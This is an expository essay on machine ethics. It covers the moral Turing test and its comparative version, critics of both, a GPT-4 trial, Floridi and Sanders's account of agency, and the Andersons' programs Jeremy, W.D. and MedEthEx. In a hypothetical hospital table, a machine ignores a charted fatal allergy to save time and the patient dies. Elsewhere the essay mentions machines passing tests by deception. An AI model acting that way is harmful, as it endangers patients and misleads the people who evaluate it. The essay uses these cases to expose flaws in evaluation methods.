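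If ethicists cannot agree on a theory, they will also disagree about whether a given machine has succeeded. Allen, Varner and Zinser borrowed a way around this from Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing had proposed to replace the question of whether machines think with a game in which a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell them apart. The moral Turing test (MTT) restricts the conversation to morality:

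1. A judge questions a person and a machine without knowing which is which.
2. Both answer the judge's questions about right and wrong.
3. The judge says which of them is the machine.
4. If judges do no better than chance, the machine has passed and counts, by this criterion, as a moral agent.

Nobody has to say which answers are correct. The human being supplies the standard, whatever theory that person holds, if any.

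One objection to the test is that it rewards talking well about morality, so a confidence trickster could outscore a decent but inarticulate person. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a version based on conduct. A judge reads paired descriptions of "actual, morally-significant actions", one performed by a person and the other by an AMA, with all clues to their identities removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than would be expected by chance.

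The longer the test, the smaller the share of correct answers needed to show that a judge can tell the machine from the human. Someone who guesses on 20 pairs will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the judge can tell the difference. With 5 pairs, only a perfect score is comparably convincing, since a guesser gets all five right about 3% of the time. A judge who can spot the machine in 70% of cases would miss a perfect score about five times in six, so a machine can easily pass a short test even if the judge can often identify it.

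In a longer test, a judge may recognize the machine because it behaves consistently better than people do, for example by never losing its temper or keeping someone else's change. The machine would then fail because it behaved better, which makes indistinguishability the wrong criterion. In the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), the judge says which of the two agents acted less morally, instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if the judges do not pick it more often than the human.

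This repair lets good machines pass, but it also lets through some that nobody should want. Imagine that a nurse and a machine each work a shift on similar wards, and that a judge compares five pairs of actions:

| Situation | The nurse | The machine | Less moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks how long the wait will be | Gives a false, soothing answer | Tells the truth | Nurse |
| A confused patient repeats a question | Snaps at the patient | Answers again patiently | Nurse |
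| A visitor leaves cash behind | Keeps it | Hands it in | Nurse |
| The shift is nearly over | Leaves ten minutes early | Finishes the round | Nurse |
| A chart warns of a fatal allergy to a drug | Withholds the drug | Gives it to save time, and the patient dies | Machine |

The comparative Moral Turing Test, proposed in "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", counts how often a judge finds the machine's action less moral than a human's, but does not weigh how serious each wrong was. If the judge picks a nurse as less moral four times and the machine once, the machine passes comfortably, even if it killed someone in that one case.

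A stricter rule would fail any machine that a judge finds worse in even one pair. It catches this case, but it would also fail a machine whose only fault was being slightly curt once. A machine that committed the same crimes as the human killer it was compared with would pass under either rule, because both rules compare it only with that person. Weighting wrongs by their gravity would help with the first problem, but somebody would have to decide how many white lies equal one death. People who hold different ethical theories would give different answers, and the test was supposed to avoid that argument.

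Wallach draws a dilemma from the paper. A machine that behaves like a human being will sometimes behave immorally, which people may not accept from a machine, while moral perfection may be beyond what any machine can compute. A workable standard has to lie somewhere between the two. Finding one may not be hard for a particular job. A hospital, for example, can require a machine to make fewer fatal errors than the staff do without requiring it to make none. The dilemma is more serious for a general-purpose machine, which has no single list of errors to count.

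### Critics and defenders of the test

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that replacing conversation with descriptions of actions does not go far enough. Someone who never helps anyone can still say correctly that helping is good, and in their view both versions of the test examine only the ability to make such judgments, not the ability to act on them. This is a fair criticism of the conversational version, but it misdescribes the other, in which the machine has performed the actions and the judge evaluates them. The remaining problem is that the judge sees only what the description includes. Writing "gave the patient the drug" without mentioning the warning on the chart changes the result.

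Thomas and Hussain build on a 2016 paper by Arnold and Scheutz, who reject the test because it rests on imitation. A machine might pass by deception, by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning, or by seeming human enough even though it could have behaved better. Arnold and Scheutz instead recommend verification, in which designers make the system's reasoning open to inspection so that others can check beforehand how it will act. Verification is clearly better for a machine that gives out drugs, since inspectors would ideally find the fault in the example before the patient died. But inspectors have to check the reasoning against some statement of what the machine ought to do, and ethicists still disagree about that. Verification also suits a system with explicit rules much better than one that learned its behaviour.

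Another objection is that any test of outward behaviour leaves out the inner side of morality. Beavers, in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, observes that people now speak of "smart" phones and cars without supposing that these are thoughtful or wise. The idea of thinking has become separated from insight and wisdom, which computational accounts of the mind have little use for. Beavers fears that the same could happen to ethics. If being moral means only passing a test, then conscience and a sense of obligation are no longer part of the concept, for people as well as for machines. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, also ask whether the neglect of "interiority" is an obstacle to such a test, and whether the test could still be a useful framework for designing machines.

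A record of good behaviour can be poorer evidence about a machine than about a person, which weakens the reply that people also judge each other by words and deeds because they cannot inspect each other's consciences. Human beings resemble one another, so a person who has behaved well in familiar situations will probably be recognizably decent in a new one. A machine might produce the same record in a quite different way, which would make its next actions harder to predict from that record. This is a practical reason to care about what happens inside the machine, even for those who think that talk of a machine's conscience makes no sense. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot criticized it in 2024 in "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test", and Bohn replied in 2025.

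### A trial with GPT-4

Language models made it possible to run something like the test. In 2024 Aharoni and colleagues gave a representative sample of 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and the other by GPT-4, then a leading language model. The participants first rated the quality of the evaluations without knowing where they came from, and rated the model's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then asked which evaluations came from a computer, and the participants identified them significantly better than chance.

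GPT-4 therefore did well by the standard of the cMTT but failed the original test. Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen this combination when they worried that judges might recognize a machine by its superiority. The trial can't show that participants recognized GPT-4 this way, because they may have noticed its writing style instead.

The trial also tested only GPT-4's comments on other people's behaviour, so the result is open to the objection that led Allen, Varner and Zinser to replace conversation with descriptions of actions. High ratings for virtuousness show that people found the comments admirable, but they are weak evidence of how the model itself would act.

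### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, did without both the test and the comparison with human beings. They argued that something can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility, and called the subject "mind-less morality". An agent, in their account, meets three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
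- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. For example, suppose an email filter learns from its user's corrections. The user sees only the messages and where they end up, and finds that the filter's rules change over time, so at that level the filter is adaptable. A programmer who reads the code sees one fixed procedure for updating some numbers, so at that level it is not. Floridi and Sanders would accept both descriptions. The question of whether the filter is an agent has no answer until someone specifies which features to consider.

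Morality then works as a threshold on an agent's observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The idea is clearest for software whose observable features are numbers. If the threshold for a drug-dispensing program is 5 milligrams an hour, dispensing 6 in a single hour makes the program evil.

The machine in the hospital example passed the cMTT, but it counts as evil under this standard if the threshold forbids giving patients drugs that will kill them. If the threshold also forbids lying to patients, the nurse counts as evil too, and the standard provides no way to rank the machine's act as worse. The definition also doesn't specify how to choose the threshold, and a harmful machine would count as good under a bad one.

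The account's main attraction is that it separates morality from responsibility. One can say that a program did wrong, and correct or withdraw it, without pretending that it deserves blame. The same analysis covers animals and organizations, which also do good and harm without obviously having the kind of mind that philosophers have usually required of a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge as a drawback that the class of moral agents now includes artificial ones. Readers who think that agency implies blame will find this unacceptable. But the label has little practical importance, because a hospital has the same reasons to withdraw a dangerous machine whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

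## Anderson, Anderson and Armen's "Towards Machine Ethics", 2004

In 2004, the same year Floridi and Sanders published their account, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop in San Jose. Allen, Varner and Zinser had doubted that a machine could compute what an ethical theory requires, and these three wrote small programs to try to do this. They called the work "machine ethics", a name Waldrop had used in 1987.

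AAAI's *Agent Organizations* workshop dealt with how groups of software agents can divide and coordinate their work. "Towards Machine Ethics" is the only title on its programme that mentions ethics. The seven-page paper was placed in the session on adaptation, just before a paper on agents that monitor themselves.

The paper argues that at least some machines need an ethical dimension, and discusses the rationale, the feasibility and the benefits of adding one. The rationale is that machines' behaviour has ethical consequences and that machines are becoming more autonomous. Feasibility was harder to sell. In a conversation that Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) published as *Towards Moral Machines*, Michael Anderson recalled that around the turn of the century most people regarded the idea as science fiction and expected it to stay that way. The project therefore kept to immediate,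 practical problems and set out to give evidence for three claims:

1. Systems can behave in ethically significant ways long before they are fully autonomous.
2. A program can represent and compute ethics.
3. Ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does.

Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting agent had already made the first claim plausible. The early programs are mainly relevant to the second. The third concerns a machine that follows principles itself, which was still a long-term goal when Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) described their progress in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. They also expected ethics to benefit, because making a theory precise enough to compute would probably sharpen it and lead to revisions.

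### Jeremy

The first program, named after Jeremy Bentham, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, call this theory ideally suited to the task, and Bentham described it as "moral arithmetic".

For each possible action, the user names every person it affects and roughly estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect on that person would be and how likely it is. Pleasantness ranges from "very pleasurable" (2) through neutral (0) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and likelihood is rated as very (0.8), somewhat (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and shows the user the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, both count as right.

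Suppose that two actions each affect two people:

| Action | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.3 |

Jeremy selects B, but its selection can depend on a single uncertain estimate. If the user rates the second person's displeasure under A "not very likely" instead of "somewhat likely", A's total rises to 1.4 and Jeremy selects A.

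Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people, and perhaps better, because a program calculates strictly and impartially. They added the condition that the machine has the same data a person would need, but most of the difficulty lies in getting that data. Gips had worried about how to measure happiness, and Allen, Varner and Zinser about consequences that continue indefinitely. Whoever fills in Jeremy's form still has to deal with both problems. Few critics had denied that a computer could do Bentham's arithmetic, which is what the program shows.

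The team itself rejected utilitarianism for a different reason. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete and practical, and to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, utilitarianism can meet the first three requirements but fails the last, because it allows people to violate someone's rights whenever doing so produces more total good. Their example is killing one person to save five.

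Jeremy's own scores produce this result. If a very likely death counts as −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 and a very likely survival as 1.6, killing the one totals −1.6 + 5 × 1.6 = 6.4 and refraining totals 1.6 − 5 × 1.6 = −6.4. The program would return the killing as the only right action.

A convinced utilitarian might accept that verdict, but no utilitarian should accept the scale's lower limit of −2, which lets a death count for at most twice as much as mild displeasure. Three people who will very likely be somewhat pleased (3 × 0.8 = 2.4) outweigh a fourth who will very likely die (0.8 × −2 = −1.6). Extending the scale would fix this, but someone would have to choose the new limit.

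### Ross's duties and W.D.

For a theory that gives rights more protection and has no duty that always comes first, the team turned to Ross. He suggested seven prima facie duties and allowed that the list could change:

- fidelity: keep promises and agreements
- reparation: make up for wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights
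- beneficence: bring about the most good
- nonmaleficence: cause the least harm
- self-improvement: develop your own abilities

The first four duties are Kantian in spirit. Beneficence and nonmaleficence split the utilitarian principle in two, so harm can count for more than an equal amount of good. The theory can therefore condemn killing one person to save five.

When duties conflict, Ross tells people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that anyone could then rationalize what they already wanted to do by declaring the convenient duty the stronger one. They argue that without a decision procedure the theory can fail all four of their requirements: the same action can be right under one duty and wrong under another, the theory may give no verdict, nobody can follow it in practice, and people can use it to justify things that experts would condemn. The charge of inconsistency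 goes too far, since a prima facie duty is a reason for an action and not a final verdict on it, but the lack of a verdict is a real problem for a programmer.

The second program, W.D., which has Ross's initials, supplies a verdict by weighing. The user enters a value for how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and the program selects the action with the highest weighted sum:

Σ w_d s_d

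Here s_d is the action's score on duty d and w_d is that duty's weight. The formula has the same form as Gips's, except that the weights apply to duties instead of persons. In Gips's example, a robot has made a promise and finds that keeping it would hurt someone. Suppose that keeping the promise scores 1 on fidelity and −1 on nonmaleficence, and that breaking it scores the reverse. If fidelity has weight 1 and nonmaleficence has weight 2, keeping the promise totals 1 − 2 = −1 and breaking it totals −1 + 2 = 1, so the robot should break it.

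With equal weights, both options total 0, and the robot is stuck between them, like Asimov's Speedy at the edge of the pool. When asked in 2021 about a machine caught between two duties, Michael Anderson said it should pick either one when time is up. He quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time."

To set the weights, the team looked to reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls had outlined in 1951. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes it as a cycle of generalizing from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalization on further cases, and repeating until principle and intuition agree. To train a machine this way, researchers collect dilemmas on which ethicists agree, have the machine learn a principle that fits them, and correct the principle when a new case contradicts it. McLaren's programs also drew on experts'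 cases, but they left the verdict to the user. The team's method measures a machine against ethicists, rather than against ordinary people as in the moral Turing test.

Later accounts disagree about how much of this dates from 2004. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, credit both Jeremy and W.D. to the workshop paper, describe W.D. as a weighted sum, and record no evaluation of it. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes W.D. as a program that learns logical rules. The weighted sum is very probably correct, because the team adopted logical rules after finding weights inadequate. The numbers in Jeremy are harder to date. The 2006 article gives them and cites a 2005 paper for the program, and AAAI's (2005) list of symposium papers includes another by the team on "Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories". It is unclear whether the 2004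 version used the same values.

### Learned rules in MedEthEx

MedEthEx, which the team introduced in 2005, applies the method to one medical dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, a health worker has to decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The program uses three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

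The team trained the program on four cases. The scores are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order:

| Case | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| 2. A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, having heard false rumours about it | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
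| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add some months, convinced that he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| 4. A patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues write that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate. Cases 1 and 3 are enough to prove this for the scores they used. Call the three weights n, b and a. For "accept" to win in case 1,

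−2n − 2b + 2a > 2n + 2b − a, so 3a > 4(n + b).

For "try again" to win in case 3,

n + b − a > −n − b + a, so n + b > a.

Together these require 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight.

The scores are part of the problem, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal counted as 6 instead of 2, weights of 11, 6 and 10 would give the same answers as MedEthEx in every possible case. The ethicists treat full autonomy almost as a veto, but the scale puts it only one point above partial autonomy.

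The team switched to inductive logic programming, a technique that takes true and false examples of a relation and searches for general rules that cover all the true ones and none of the false ones. The relation here is that one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. The four cases supplied the true examples, and the same cases with the actions swapped supplied the false ones. MedEthEx then learned to prefer one action to another if at least one of these conditions holds, where each number is the first action's score minus the second's:

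1. autonomy is at least 3
2. nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
3. nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
4. beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

The rules for this dilemma amount to a simple principle: a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a large benefit. There are 18 possible cases, because a refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and the possible harm and the possible benefit each have three levels. Four of these cases were enough to produce a principle that covers all 18.

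This result is more useful than a list of weights because a hospital could debate the principle before adopting it. But it is weak evidence that the machine can handle new moral problems, because the other 14 cases are combinations of the same few scores. The test also had no independent judge, since the correct answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

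The rules also go beyond the four training cases. None of these cases involves a refusal that would cause a small harm with no loss of benefit, yet the program recommends challenging such a refusal because its learning method is biased toward rules that restrict as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues take the learned principle as support for Ross's view that harm matters more than lost benefit, but that support rests partly on this bias.

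It was still unclear in 2006 whether the principle carried over to other problems. Anderson and colleagues planned to test it on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and to see whether the method worked with larger sets of duties and in fields other than medicine.

### Objections from utilitarians and Kantians

Lucas and Comstock, who defend utilitarianism, accuse the Andersons of begging the question. The Andersons prefer Ross because his theory allows exceptions that utilitarianism does not, but an exception is an improvement only if the utilitarian answer was wrong. Lucas and Comstock propose that people have one overriding duty, which is to bring about enough expected welfare, but not necessarily the most possible, and that artificial agents have the same duties as people.

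The accusation is partly fair. The Andersons ruled out utilitarianism in advance by requiring agreement with the intuitions of ethicists, most of whom reject it. But Lucas and Comstock also start by assuming that results determine what is right, and argue for it only later. Their weaker standard doesn't remove the counterexample. If any action that produces enough welfare is permissible, the one that produces the most is permissible too, so an agent may still kill one person to save five. A critic could also doubt that machines have the same duties as people, since a patient might accept a risky decision from a doctor but not from a device.

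Hooker and Kim object to relying on intuitions at all, because intuitions conflict. Following Kant, they want to derive a machine's principles from the conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent. On their view, a person acts for reasons, so every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which is also the form of a machine's instructions. They state the resulting principles in formal logic and argue that a machine could use them to explain its actions. They also claim to give a better account of when to respect someone's autonomy, the duty that mostly determines MedEthEx's verdicts.

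This would free the machine from the opinions of a particular group of experts. But as with Kant's test, somebody still has to decide which reasons the machine is acting on and how to describe them. And if a coherent principle required doctors to override every religious refusal, many people would take that as evidence against the principle, and so would still be relying on intuition.

The Andersons respond to ethical disagreement by limiting what machines do. In their contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, they recommend keeping people in the loop where there is no agreement on the ethics. They have also argued that people will agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another. The restriction deals with Hooker and Kim's worry about conflicting intuitions, but it leaves the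 hardest cases to people. It does not answer Lucas and Comstock, who could say that the view ethicists agree on is mistaken.

### Who supplies the scores

All three programs start from numbers that a person has entered. In MedEthEx, the health worker answers questions about the patient and the program converts the answers into scores, so the health worker has already made much of the moral judgment. If a doctor accepts that the man in case 1 holds his religious beliefs freely, the program will tell the doctor to let him refuse the antibiotic. If another doctor suspects pressure from his family and answers differently, the program will say to try again. The patient's life may therefore depend on which doctor is on duty, even though the program applies the same principle to both doctors' answers.

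Anderson and colleagues gave this as a reason to begin with advisers, since an adviser can ask people for information that a machine cannot yet gather on its own. The limitation remained common for years. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that about three in four of the systems they surveyed needed a user to prepare the input by hand. An autonomous machine would have to judge for itself whether a frightened patient's refusal is his own, and neither the weights nor the learned rules help it do so.

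The rule of acting only on consensus has also proved hard to keep. For years the Andersons held that machines should not act autonomously where lives are at stake, because such decisions are too controversial. By 2021 Susan Leigh Anderson had made an exception for driverless cars, arguing that they would kill fewer people than human drivers do. She suggested that the public might accept them if a majority chose what the cars should do when a death is unavoidable. She regarded this as consistent with her old view, since people would still make the decision in advance. But her proposal replaces agreement among ethicists with a majority vote, in a case where ethicists do not agree.
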